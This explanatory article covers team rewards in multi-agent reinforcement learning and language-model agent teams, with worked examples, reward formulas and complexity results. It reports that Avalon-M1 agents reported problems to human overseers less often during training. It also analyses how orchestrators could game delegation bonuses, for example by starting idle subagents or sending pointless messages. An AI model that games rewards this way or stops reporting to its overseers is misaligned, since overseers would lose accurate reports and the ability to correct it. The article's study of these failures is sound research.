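# Team objectives for cooperating simulated agents, and how they combine with each agent's own goals

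## Agents, rewards and teams in simulated worlds

A team objective is a single score for how well a group of artificial agents has done at a task, such as how many parcels a fleet of simulated robots has delivered or whether a group of language models has found the right answer. Designers can train every agent on that score, reward each agent for what it achieves itself, or mix the two. The choice affects whether the agents share information and divide the work, or get in each other's way and leave the work to others. The subject belongs mainly to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of its vocabulary comes from game theory and the economics of organisations.

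### How an agent learns from reward

In this field, an agent is a program that observes part of a situation and chooses actions in it. For example, an agent might move around a small grid with apples on some of its squares. At every step it observes the squares around it and either moves one square or picks up an apple beside it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action. A lookup table would be enough for a grid this small, but in most current systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

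After each action, the environment produces a number called the reward, which here is 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. The return is the sum of the rewards in one complete run, or episode. Many designers reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, an apple counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third, so a policy that takes a short route to the apple scores higher than one that wanders.

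Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the return. The agent starts by moving mostly at random and occasionally finds an apple. The training algorithm makes actions more probable if they preceded an unusually good return and less probable if they preceded a poor one, and after thousands of episodes the agent walks to the apples. The algorithm uses only the reward, with no examples of correct moves, so it also reinforces steps that came before a good return but did nothing to produce it.

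When a second agent, B, joins agent A in the grid, each agent's surroundings include another learner. Their two policies together are called their joint policy. If B usually clears the left half of the grid, A learns to favour going right, but what A has learned is out of date once B's policy changes. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this breaks an assumption behind almost all single-agent methods, that the same action in the same state always leads to the same probabilities of each outcome. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is proven to reach the best policy for a lone learner in a small world, but it loses that guarantee when several agents run it side by side.

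### Three ways to reward two agents

Suppose that in one episode A picks up five apples and B picks up one. If each agent receives only its own reward, A gets 5 and B gets 1. If the designer uses a shared reward, both get the team score, which in this grid is the total of 6. In a mixture, each agent's combined reward is

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team reward,

where τ, the team weight, is a number from 0 to 1. Let the team's part be the average per agent, 3, so that it has the same scale as the agents' own rewards. With τ at one half, A then gets 4 and B gets 2.

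Shared reward is attractive because an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's, but it is hard to learn from. B may have spent most of the episode standing in a corner, yet it receives the same reward of 6 as A, so the algorithm reinforces standing in corners. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single reward for everybody does not separate the agent whose action earned it from a teammate that did not help. Working out which agents' actions caused the team's result is called the credit assignment problem. It is worst early in training, when every agent is still trying things out and each one's reward fluctuates as the others experiment.

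Individual rewards are easier to learn from than a team reward, because each agent's reward depends mostly on its own actions. But they leave out how one agent's actions help or harm another, and in some situations that omission ruins the result for both.

In a version of the grid with a water tap, each of the two agents collects four apples if neither waters. An agent that spends time at the tap gives up two apples it would otherwise have picked, but three extra apples grow, and the two agents pick equal shares of those.

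| | A's apples | B's apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither waters | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Only A waters | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Both water | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If A counts only its own apples, it does better not to water, whatever B does. It gets 4 apples instead of 3.5 if B doesn't water, and 5.5 instead of 5 if B does. The same holds for B. Two agents that each learn to maximise their own reward will therefore settle at four apples each, although they would get five each if both watered. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by not contributing, yet all do worse if nobody contributes than if everyone does. Du and colleagues describe it as a tension between individual and collective rationality.

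The outcome in which neither agent waters is also an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent in it.

Shared reward changes the sums. Watering always adds one apple to the total, so under the team score each agent does better to water, and the equilibrium moves to the bottom row of the table. With a mixture the answer depends on the weight. Watering changes A's own reward by −0.5 and the team average by +0.5, so the combined reward changes by τ − 0.5, and watering pays only if the team weight is above one half. (The threshold comes from the numbers in this example. If the tap produced more apples, a smaller weight would do.)

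Language models have faced a similar dilemma. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four copies of a small model one private number, written out in English, and asked the group to list all four in ascending order. The team succeeded if any one agent submitted the complete list. Groups trained on a shared team reward solved 93% of problems they had not seen before, compared with 13% for groups in which each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. Sending a number helped only the sender's teammates, so under individual reward it earned the sender nothing. During training, more and more of the agents on individual reward read their messages before sending any, and many ended up never sending at all, which leaves every agent without a full list when all four wait.

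Jha and colleagues also ran a task without this conflict. The agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could reach alone, and a report of an exhausted branch helped every agent earn its own reward. The two arrangements performed about equally well on this task. The experiment covered only these two tasks, with models of under two billion parameters and one training run per condition, so the size of the gap may well change with other models. The contrast between the tasks is more useful than the size of the gap. Individual reward hurt performance when an agent could help its teammates only by doing something that brought it no reward, and the grid example gives reason to expect trouble in the same situation.

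### What counts as a simulated agent

The apple grid is a toy version of the environments that most of this research uses. Many are games in which an agent controls one character or one military unit. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, name two common tests for teams with a single reward, which are combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft and pursuit games in which several agents must corner a fleeing one. In other environments, simulated robots find their way past one another to separate destinations. An agent can also be stationary, such as a set of lights at a junction in a traffic simulation.

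Since about 2025, the term has also covered language-model agents that work in software environments. Such an agent observes text (its task, tool outputs and messages from teammates) and acts by generating text, some of which is a command to a tool or a message to another agent. The teams in Jha and colleagues' experiment consist of copies of one model, so all members have the same policy. They are still separate agents because each has its own history and its own copy of the task, and sees the messages its teammates send but not their reasoning. Two copies of one policy behave differently when they have observed different things.

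Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents in 147 such environments, spread over software engineering, finance, scientific research and games. "Simulated" describes some of these only loosely, since the software that such a team writes is real. In all these cases, the environment works out the consequences of the agents' actions and issues a reward, and designers can run it repeatedly. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process can formally model both a StarCraft squad and a group of language models.

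### Objective, reward and learned goal

Discussions of what a team of agents is for tend to treat three separate questions as one: what the group should achieve, what each agent's reward measures, and what each agent pursues after training.

The people who set the task choose the group's objective, which in the grid might be to collect all the apples by the end of the episode. The reward is meant to help the agents achieve that objective, but designers often make the two differ on purpose because a closer and more frequent signal speeds up learning. Wang and colleagues describe traffic systems in which each set of lights is rewarded for keeping the queue at its own junction short, while engineers judge the whole network by average travel time. Lights that send cars on to an already crowded neighbouring junction can earn a high reward while increasing the average travel time. Wang and colleagues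 warn that such local rewards can lead to selfish behaviour, even though the designer introduced them to serve the shared objective.

Jiang and colleagues use "cooperative" both for agents that all receive the same reward and for agents that receive different rewards whose sum is the group's objective. In the second case, the agents share an objective but not a reward, so the watering dilemma can occur in full. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "cooperative" whether a system's agents have any incentive to help one another.

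Reward shapes a policy only in the situations that occur during training, so it doesn't determine what the agent will pursue in new ones. Suppose the apples always lay along the north wall during training. A policy that heads for apples and a policy that heads north would earn identical returns, and further training in that grid would not separate them. If the apples were then scattered, the second policy would still walk to the north wall, even with no apples there. "Pursue" and "goal" are shorthand here for what a policy reliably brings about, including in new situations, and need not imply that the network contains anything like a wish.

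Training can also change behaviour that the reward does not cover. The organisations in *Avalon-M1* earned a collective reward for results on tasks, but none for reporting problems to human overseers. In tests during training, Zarov and colleagues found that such reporting declined in two of three scenarios, while the agents still almost always refused to take harmful actions. They suspect that the missing reward caused the decline, though their experiments do not isolate its effect.

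### From team theory to language-model teams

Economists studied groups with a common objective well before machine learning researchers trained them. Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed studying teams as a first step towards a scientific account of organisations, because a team is a particularly simple organisation. He and Roy Radner developed the idea in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Members of such a team need no incentive to cooperate, so the remaining problem is to decide who should know what and which rule each member should follow. Machine learning researchers took up the related problem of getting agents to find such rules by themselves. Jiang and colleagues trace the practice of letting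 each agent run its own learning algorithm to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan, and Du and colleagues trace the model in which all agents have one reward function to Craig Boutilier in 1996. Around 2018 and 2019, researchers applied these methods to complex video games in which agents cooperated with their teammates against another team. The best-known system is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 and whose designers mixed individual and team reward. In 2025 several groups applied multi-agent reinforcement learning to language models, mostly with the roles or the order of turns fixed in advance. The two systems of 2026 go further in different ways. Zarov and colleagues built in a chief executive that hires specialists and trained the whole organisation on one collective reward. Jha and colleagues specified neither roles nor turn order and relied on the shared reward to produce whatever organisation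 the task required.

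## How a team's score is defined

The team score in the apple grid was the total number of apples. Two scores that look equally sensible can lead a team to do different things. A score can come from a result measured outside the team, such as whether a program passes its tests. It can also combine the members' individual rewards, using a rule the designer has to choose.

### Results measured from outside

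An outside measurement does not depend on which agent did what. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a main agent researches a question with the help of subagents, and a separate language model marks the main agent's final answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. This mark determines the reward for the whole team. The drawback of a yes-or-no score is that a team that nearly succeeded gets the same score as one that never started.

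Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks that allow partial credit, because they stopped every training run at a deadline and counted what the team had earned by then. In software engineering, the measure can be the proportion of tests that the current program passes, and in finance, the change in a portfolio's value. If a task were scored only on completion, stopping a run early could leave the algorithm with nothing to learn from.

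A formula that seems to weigh members' rewards against one another may only give an outside result. In Avalon-M1, the environment attaches each reward to the tool call that triggered it, so one agent may receive everything because it happens to run the final test. Zarov and colleagues add up all members' rewards, which in such a case gives the outside result, whichever agent triggered it. The choice of rule for combining rewards matters more when each reward measures how well a member has done by its own standard.

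### Five ways to combine rewards

Suppose three delivery robots, A, B and C, can reach one of two outcomes. Their own rewards are 9, 1 and 1 in the first outcome, and 4, 3 and 3 in the second.

| Rule | Team score | (9, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) | Higher-scoring outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All rewards added | 11 | 10 | (9, 1, 1) |
| Mean | Sum divided by number of members | 3.67 | 3.33 | (9, 1, 1) |
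| Minimum | Lowest reward | 1 | 3 | (4, 3, 3) |
| Maximum | Highest reward | 9 | 4 | (9, 1, 1) |
| Product | All rewards multiplied | 9 | 36 | (4, 3, 3) |

For a team of fixed size, the sum and the mean always rank outcomes in the same order. Both rules score (9, 1, 1) above (4, 3, 3), because A gains five points while B and C lose only two each. The rules can disagree when the team's size can change. Adding a fourth robot with a reward of 2 to (4, 3, 3) would raise the sum from 10 to 12 but lower the mean from 3.33 to 3. A team that maximises the sum gains from any recruit with a positive reward, whereas one that maximises the mean can gain by dropping its lowest earner.

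If the team's score is the minimum of its members' scores, it protects the worst-off member however much the others lose. For example, (3, 3, 3) ranks above (100, 100, 2). If the team's score is the maximum, only the best performer's score matters, so (9, 0, 0) ranks equal to (9, 8, 8).

The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one member's reward makes up for halving another's. A's reward falls by more than half between the first outcome and the second, but B's and C's triple. If any member's reward is zero, the product is zero, which stops the team from ignoring anyone completely. But if one member is stuck at zero, the others can't raise the score. The rule fails with negative rewards, since two members at −1 have the same product as two members at +1.

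A weakness of the sum is that it depends on the units of each reward. If the designer halves the scale of A's reward, the outcomes become (4.5, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 3), and the second now has the higher sum, by 8 to 6.5, even though the robots' behavior hasn't changed. The product for the second outcome is still four times that for the first.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding rewards comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was writing about societies. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved a theorem with three premises:

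- Each member maximises expected utility. A number, the member's utility, measures how good each outcome is for it, and the member ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of that number.
- The group also maximises expected utility, with a utility function of its own.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too.

It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

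W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that the group's valuation of a gamble can depend only on the members' expected utilities, because every member is indifferent between two gambles that agree on those. If the robots' rewards are treated as utilities, a fair coin toss between (9, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3) gives the members expected utilities of (6.5, 2, 2), halfway between the two outcomes. Since the group maximises expected utility, its value for the coin toss must also be halfway between its values for the two outcomes. The same reasoning holds for every pair of outcomes and every probability, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

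The theorem does not determine the weights. Its premises allow a weight to be zero or negative. Ruling that out requires the stronger premise that the group prefers any option that some members prefer and none opposes. The theorem also does not fix the units of each agent's utility, since halving the scale of A's utility and doubling its weight describes the same group. A designer who adds up the agents' rewards has therefore chosen weights, perhaps without noticing.

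Small differences in weight can have large effects. Suppose A and B are dividing ten apples, each agent's utility is the number of apples it gets, and A's weight is 1.1 while B's is 1. The weighted sum is highest when A gets all ten. If each agent's utility is instead the square root of its number of apples, so that every further apple adds less, the sum is highest when A gets about 5.5. A weighted sum can therefore favour an even division, but only when the members' utilities already have diminishing returns.

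Critics have attacked all three premises. Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that people often fail to maximise expected utility. Many prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people tend to prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, and no assignment of utilities fits both choices. This is less of a problem for trained agents, because the usual algorithms aim at expected return, but the reward must then already express the intended attitude to risk. For tasks such as building up wealth, Zarov and colleagues used an objective that lies between expected wealth and the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes ruin very costly. (Logarithms also give the product a place in Harsanyi's scheme. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a team that adds up log rewards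 ranks certain outcomes exactly as the product does.)

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in a 1967 comment on the theorem. In his example, a single indivisible good can go to either of two people, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but a group that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss, because the toss's value is the average of two equal values. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that judgements on behalf of a society are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. A designer of delivery robots may not care about fairness, in which case Diamond's objection does not apply.

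The third premise causes more trouble for simulated teams. Suppose two agents can work under either of two arrangements. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both succeed or both fail. In the second, it decides which one of them succeeds. Each agent succeeds half the time either way, so an agent that cares only about its own success is indifferent, and the premise requires the team to be indifferent too. But a team that needs just one correct answer gets it half the time under the first arrangement and every time under the second. If the task needs both agents, such as lifting a crate, the team succeeds half the time under the first arrangement and never under the second. The expected sum of successes is 1 in all these cases, so a team trained on the sum would have no reason to choose the better arrangement. The maximum of the agents' scores is a better team score when one success is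 enough, and the minimum is better when both agents must succeed.

A defender of Harsanyi could answer that the agents should care about the team's result, and so would not be indifferent. That saves the premise but makes the theorem trivial. If every member's utility is already the team score, a weighted sum of those utilities is just the team score, and the designer still has to decide how to define it.

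In *Team Preferences* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that a team can have preferences of its own, which need not be built from those of its members. His opening example is his own family planning a summer holiday, where the discussion starts from what "we" prefer. On his account, team members can reason directly from such a shared ranking (philosophers call this team reasoning). When the members are people, a ranking that need not be derived from their interests may serve some of them badly. A designer of artificial agents avoids much of that difficulty by writing the objective down. For example, "all tests pass" is a good team objective even if no agent has a separate preference about tests.

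### The reward in s³

Jha and colleagues score their groups of language models by the best result that any member achieves, less a charge for the text the team generates:

R = S × (1 − λ × min(1, T ÷ NL))

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. T is the total number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes) that the agents generate. N is the number of agents, L is the maximum number of tokens each agent may generate, and λ is 0.25. In the maze task, four agents may each generate 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in total. A team that finds the exit using half of this total scores 0.875, a team that uses all of it to find the exit scores 0.75, and a team that fails scores 0.

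The token penalty applies only to successful teams so that training doesn't reinforce giving up. If failing teams were penalized too, a team that gave up at once would score higher than one that searched hard and failed. With λ below 1, any successful team also scores higher than any failing team, however many tokens it uses.

Jha and colleagues prefer the maximum to a sum or an average. They argue that a sum would make a larger team worth more simply because it is larger. That is true of the raw score, but it would have made little difference in their experiment. All their teams had four agents during training, and the algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by four would not change the result. The argument matters if teams of different sizes compete on the same problem.

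Jha and colleagues have a stronger case against the average. An average rewards each agent for being right itself, which they expect to encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. In the number-listing task, a team needs only one agent with the full list. Under an average, a team with one such agent would get only a quarter of the possible score, and its members would gain by using tokens to help the other three submit the same list. The same applies to the sum for a team of fixed size, since the sum is four times the average. The controls they list include individual rewards and a ban on messages, but no team trained on a sum or an average, so the choice is supported by argument rather than by experiment.

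Jha and colleagues also write that under the maximum, adding agents helps only if those agents contribute. An agent can contribute just by making another attempt. If each of four agents solves a problem 30% of the time and they never communicate, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. The token charge doesn't discourage adding agents for this purpose, because it depends on the fraction of the allowance that a team uses. Sixteen agents that use half of their allowance incur the same charge as four agents that use half of theirs, though they generate four times as much text. Jha and colleagues therefore compare their teams with the same number of agents working alone. This comparison, which isn't part of the reward, separates the effect of cooperation from that of extra attempts.

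Using the maximum as the team's score also works poorly when nobody can recognise the right answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, four agents can each pick a different one and get full marks without knowing anything. This isn't a problem in a maze, where an exit is easy to recognise. But on a medical question, a team that had learned to agree on one answer would help a user more than a team that gave four conflicting ones.

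### Paying a team for its organisation

Jha and colleagues neither reward nor penalise messages as such. Other developers add terms that pay for the organisation itself, usually because a model that has never delegated has no experience of delegation succeeding. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe a model from the company Moonshot AI that learns to split a task among subagents. Training changes only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. Its reward is

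r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures success at the task. The r_parallel term pays for starting subagents and is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything alone. The r_finish term pays for subtasks that subagents complete. It addresses "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. Both weights fall to zero over the course of training, so that the final policy answers to r_perf alone.

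The Kimi Team also limit the number of critical steps in each run. For every stage, they count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the subagent that takes the most steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide twelve steps of work equally among three subagents, the stage has 1 + 4 = 5 critical steps. If it instead gives ten steps to one subagent and one step to each of the others, the stage has 11. Adding idle subagents doesn't reduce the count.

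*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar mixture of incentives for DeepSeek's agent teams. The reward combines task performance with a bonus for delegating and for sending messages, and subtracts a penalty for latency, the time the team takes. The developers calculate latency from token counts at fixed speeds plus the measured running time of tools, so that busy servers don't distort it. They add up the time along the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. The description gives no weights and no formula for the whole reward. If the latency penalty also applies to failed attempts, agents have an incentive to give up early, which Jha and colleagues designed their token charge to avoid.

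Zarov and colleagues use a penalty instead of a bonus. In Avalon-M1, each run has a budget for the number of specialists that the chief executive may hire, and the team loses a fixed amount for every place left empty. A team with a budget of eight that hires five loses that amount three times. The amount varies with the scale of the environment's rewards. They say the penalty is meant to force the model to learn in an organisational setting. The deadline pushes teams to work quickly, but two teams that earn the same before it receive the same reward even if one finishes earlier.

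All these terms can raise a team's reward without improving its work. Suppose the reward is 1 for a solved task plus 0.05 for each subagent started, up to eight. An orchestrator that solves half its tasks alone averages 0.5. If it also starts eight subagents and ignores them, it averages 0.9, the same as if it solved nine tasks in ten with no subagents. A finish-rate term would discourage starting subagents that never complete anything, but the orchestrator could satisfy it by giving them trivial tasks. An Avalon-M1 chief executive can likewise avoid the penalty by hiring eight specialists and leaving them idle. Under DeepSeek's reward, a teammate with time to spare could send pointless messages without lengthening the chain of steps that determines latency.

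Making the bonus small is less of a safeguard than it looks. Take the rule that compares eight attempts at one problem, and suppose all eight fail but four of them earn a bonus of 0.1 for delegating. The mean is 0.05 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the delegating attempts a training signal of +1 and the others −1. These are the same signals that four successes and four failures would produce. On problems that are still too hard for the team, a tiny bonus can therefore steer the training entirely. (The s³ reward gives every failure exactly 0, so a group of failures produces no signal at all.)

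*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Zhang (2026), lists related failures. Agents rewarded for tool calls make redundant ones, and agents whose messages are scored by a judge write longer ones. Zhang considers *Kimi K2.5* the clearest public example of treating organisational rewards as temporary, and reasons that an orchestrator will later exploit any reward term strong enough to teach it to start subagents. The survey describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speedup, whereas the Kimi Team call it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for starting subagents. The difference matters because a real speedup is much harder to fake. In the work surveyed, Zhang found no principled schedule for lowering the weights on organisational rewards, and no method that adjusts them automatically during training.

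Results from finished systems give some reason to doubt that more delegation improves the work. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work while running only a moderate number. Kimi's training bonus may not explain its high number, since Qwen3.5 also ran unusually many at once. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), general-purpose multi-agent methods scored below a single agent on two benchmarks of terminal work and programming, with each of two underlying models. DeepSeek's preliminary results favor teams. On a set of programming tasks with an eight-hour limit, 30% of its teams' attempts came close to a perfect score, against 20% for single agents. But the developers compared the strongest team configurations they had observed with the strongest single-agent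 ones, and a team working in parallel can do more computation in eight hours. The comparison is evidence that teams can help on long programming tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of the collaboration bonus.

Designers can also collect information about collaboration without putting it into the score. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, a second judging task labels each subagent's report by how useful it could be to the research, without access to the main agent's final answer or to whether the team was right. The labels determine which subagents' actions receive the training signal, but not the team's reward. A subagent might still learn to write reports that earn good labels, but good labels can't make a wrong final answer count as a success.

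## When a group with one score behaves like one agent

Once a team has a single score, it is tempting to treat the whole team as one agent that maximises it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Every member gets the same payoff from every outcome.
- Every member has the same information whenever it acts.
- All members follow one joint plan.

If all of these hold, the team does what a single agent with that payoff and information would do if it controlled every member.

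Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. If both go, they jam. The team scores a point only if a robot with a parcel goes through alone. Each robot can go or wait, so a single agent controlling both would have four actions, one for each combination of moves. Its policy would pick one of the four for every situation it could recognise, and a joint plan for two robots with the same information does the same. The robots and the single agent therefore choose from the same plans with the same expected scores, so the same plan is best for both.

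If the shared information covers everything relevant in the world, the team's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting over time. Any single-agent method therefore applies, though the problem may be large. Ten robots with five moves each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combined actions.

Designers can give agents the same payoff through a shared reward. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) requires only that a team's members have no private goals. Other theories of teamwork also require the members to commit jointly to the goal, or to reach a mutual belief about when they have achieved it. Pynadath and Tambe value these only as far as they raise the team's score. A joint plan is harder to guarantee than a shared payoff, because agents with the same payoff and information may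 each pick a different plan from several equally good ones.

The premise of shared information fails most often. Robot A knows whether it is carrying a parcel itself but can't see into B's compartment.

### A team whose members see different things

The standard model for this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has eight elements. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action, "partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the situation, and "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and actions.

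| Element | At the doorway | In the s³ language-model teams |
|---|---|---|
| A set of agents | A and B | N copies of one model |
| A set of states | Which robots have parcels | Each agent's task state, history, unread messages and remaining tokens |
| A set of actions for each agent | Go or wait | Generated text, including tool calls and messages |
| Transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state | A parcel leaves if its robot goes through alone | Tools run, messages arrive and token budgets shrink |
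| One reward function for the whole team | 1 for a delivered parcel | The team reward |
| A set of possible observations for each agent | Its own load | Its own task input, tool results, notifications and the messages it reads |
| Observation probabilities, which give the chance of each agent seeing each thing | Each robot always sees its own load correctly | What each agent receives after the team has acted |
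| A horizon, which is the number of steps | One | Finite, because tokens run out |

Jha and colleagues give the correspondence in the right-hand column. In this model, an agent's policy assigns an action to every possible history of the agent's own observations. It can't depend on what a teammate saw unless that information has reached the agent.

The number of such policies grows very fast with the number of steps. If an agent sees a zero or a one at each step and then picks one of two actions, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible histories over three steps. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies for one agent and about 268 million joint policies for two. With a fourth step, the number of joint policies rises to about a billion billion.

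### Why two agents are so much harder than one

No algorithm, even one that avoids trying every joint policy, can find the best one efficiently in every case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) showed this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000. They proved that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, if there are at least two.

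NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. A problem is in this class if a correct guess at the answer can be written down and checked in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be converted into this one, so it is as hard as any of them. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues expect that any exact method will need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For one agent that sees the whole state, the same question is P-complete, so polynomial-time algorithms can solve it. For one agent that sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time, compared with the doubly exponential time expected for a team.

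The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square grid. The puzzle specifies the tile in the top left corner and which types of tile may lie side by side or one above the other, and the task is to decide whether the whole grid can be filled. A short description can define an enormous grid because the width is written in binary, and twenty digits are enough for a grid about a million cells wide.

Bernstein and colleagues turn this puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random, tells each agent one of them, and asks each for a tile. The team loses a point if the answers could not belong to one valid tiling, for example if the cells are neighbours and the tiles clash, or both agents were given the same cell and named different tiles. Because neither agent knows which cell the other was given, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies follow the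 same valid tiling of the whole grid. A perfect joint policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

If each agent knew both cells, the agents would only need to look up two tiles that fit together for those cells, not a complete tiling. The problem is hard only because each agent lacks information about the other's observation, since both want the same thing and could agree on any plan in advance.

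This result applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and training a team to a good but imperfect policy may be much easier. Some restricted problems are also easier to solve exactly. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the question is only NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another's state or observations and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. Two robots that clean separate rooms for a joint score would meet these conditions, unless they shared a doorway.

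### What free communication restores

Pynadath and Tambe add messages to the model and give each message a penalty, which may be zero. Messages earn no reward in themselves, so a message can help the team only by changing what its recipients know, and therefore what they do.

They then prove that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's score, and messages arrive instantly and without errors, no communication policy is better than having every agent broadcast everything it observes. Agents that know all the observations can work out what each teammate would have known and done under any other policy, such as staying silent or even lying, and then do the same. Full communication therefore never lowers the team's score, and it may allow a better plan. Once every agent has all the observations, the team's problem becomes that of a single agent who observes everything the team does.

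| What the agents observe | Without communication | With free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete (three or more agents) | P-complete |
| Their combined observations leave it uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In the top and bottom rows, communication makes no difference because the agents have nothing to tell one another. A team with no observations has an easier planning problem than one whose members each see something different, though it usually scores worse.

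Communication is limited in language-model teams because reading a message takes time and fills part of the recipient's context, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account. In Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues give every agent read-only access to its teammates' complete records of work. But an agent that read eight such records in full would have little room or time for its own task, and a new message reaches an agent only at its next turn. The agents in s³ can also leave messages unread. Agents in teams like these have to choose what is worth sharing, and the single-agent model doesn't include that choice.

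### The imagined coordinator

Even without free communication, team members usually have some information in common. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use this common information to turn the team's problem into a single-agent one. They imagine a coordinator that knows only the information all members share. It gives each member a prescription, which is a rule for turning private information into an action, because the best action may depend on private observations the coordinator doesn't have.

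At the doorway, each robot knows whether it has a parcel, but not whether the other does. Suppose both robots can also see a light that shows whether the day is busy or quiet, which are equally likely. Each robot has a parcel with probability 0.8 on a busy day and 0.2 on a quiet day, independently of the other. The coordinator sees the light but not the parcels. It can give each robot one of four rules: always go, never go, go if loaded, or go if empty. The table shows the chance of a delivery under the two best pairs of rules, and the highest possible chance if each robot knew the other's load.

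| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| A goes if loaded, B waits | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both go if loaded | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Each robot knows both loads | 0.36 | 0.96 |

On a quiet day the coordinator should tell both robots to go if loaded, because they will rarely both have parcels. On a busy day that rule would usually cause a jam, so one robot should wait, and it doesn't matter which. The team then delivers a parcel 56% of the time on average, compared with 66% if the robots knew each other's loads. The coordinator can't close this ten-point gap because it doesn't know the loads either.

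The coordinator also shortens the search. Each robot can face four combinations of light and load, which allows 2⁴ = 16 policies per robot and 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two colours of light separately and compare 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in total. Nayyar and colleagues use the same numbers to illustrate their method.

When the problem lasts for several steps, the coordinator keeps a probability for each possible combination of the world's state and the members' private information, and updates these probabilities whenever something new becomes known to everyone. If both robots go and jam on a quiet day, the coordinator can conclude without any messages that both have parcels, because the rule told empty robots to wait. For the next step it can send A through and keep B back, which guarantees a delivery.

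The coordinator is thus one agent that sees part of the state and whose actions are sets of rules. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one. Any plan for the members can be rewritten as a plan for the coordinator with the same expected score, and vice versa. Standard methods for a single agent with partial observations can then find the best rules by working backwards from the last step. The team does not need a real coordinator when it acts, because every member has the common information and knows the plan, so each can work out its own current rule.

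The method turns the team into a single agent, but that agent's problem is not easy in general. A member with ten private bits that it has not shared can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations, and with two possible actions it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for choosing between them. The method helps most when members regularly pool what they know. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) presents it as a method for a subclass of problems, such as those in which teams share information periodically or after a delay.

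### What copies of one model have in common

The agents in Avalon-M1, like those in s³, all run on the same network weights. The chief executive differs from a specialist only in its context, meaning its instructions and what it has seen and done.

Shared weights can provide much of a joint plan. Training that strengthens a habit in one copy strengthens it in all of them, so the whole team can adopt the same convention. In the number-listing task, about half of the s³ teams initially included an agent that never sent its number. By the end of training, each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams.

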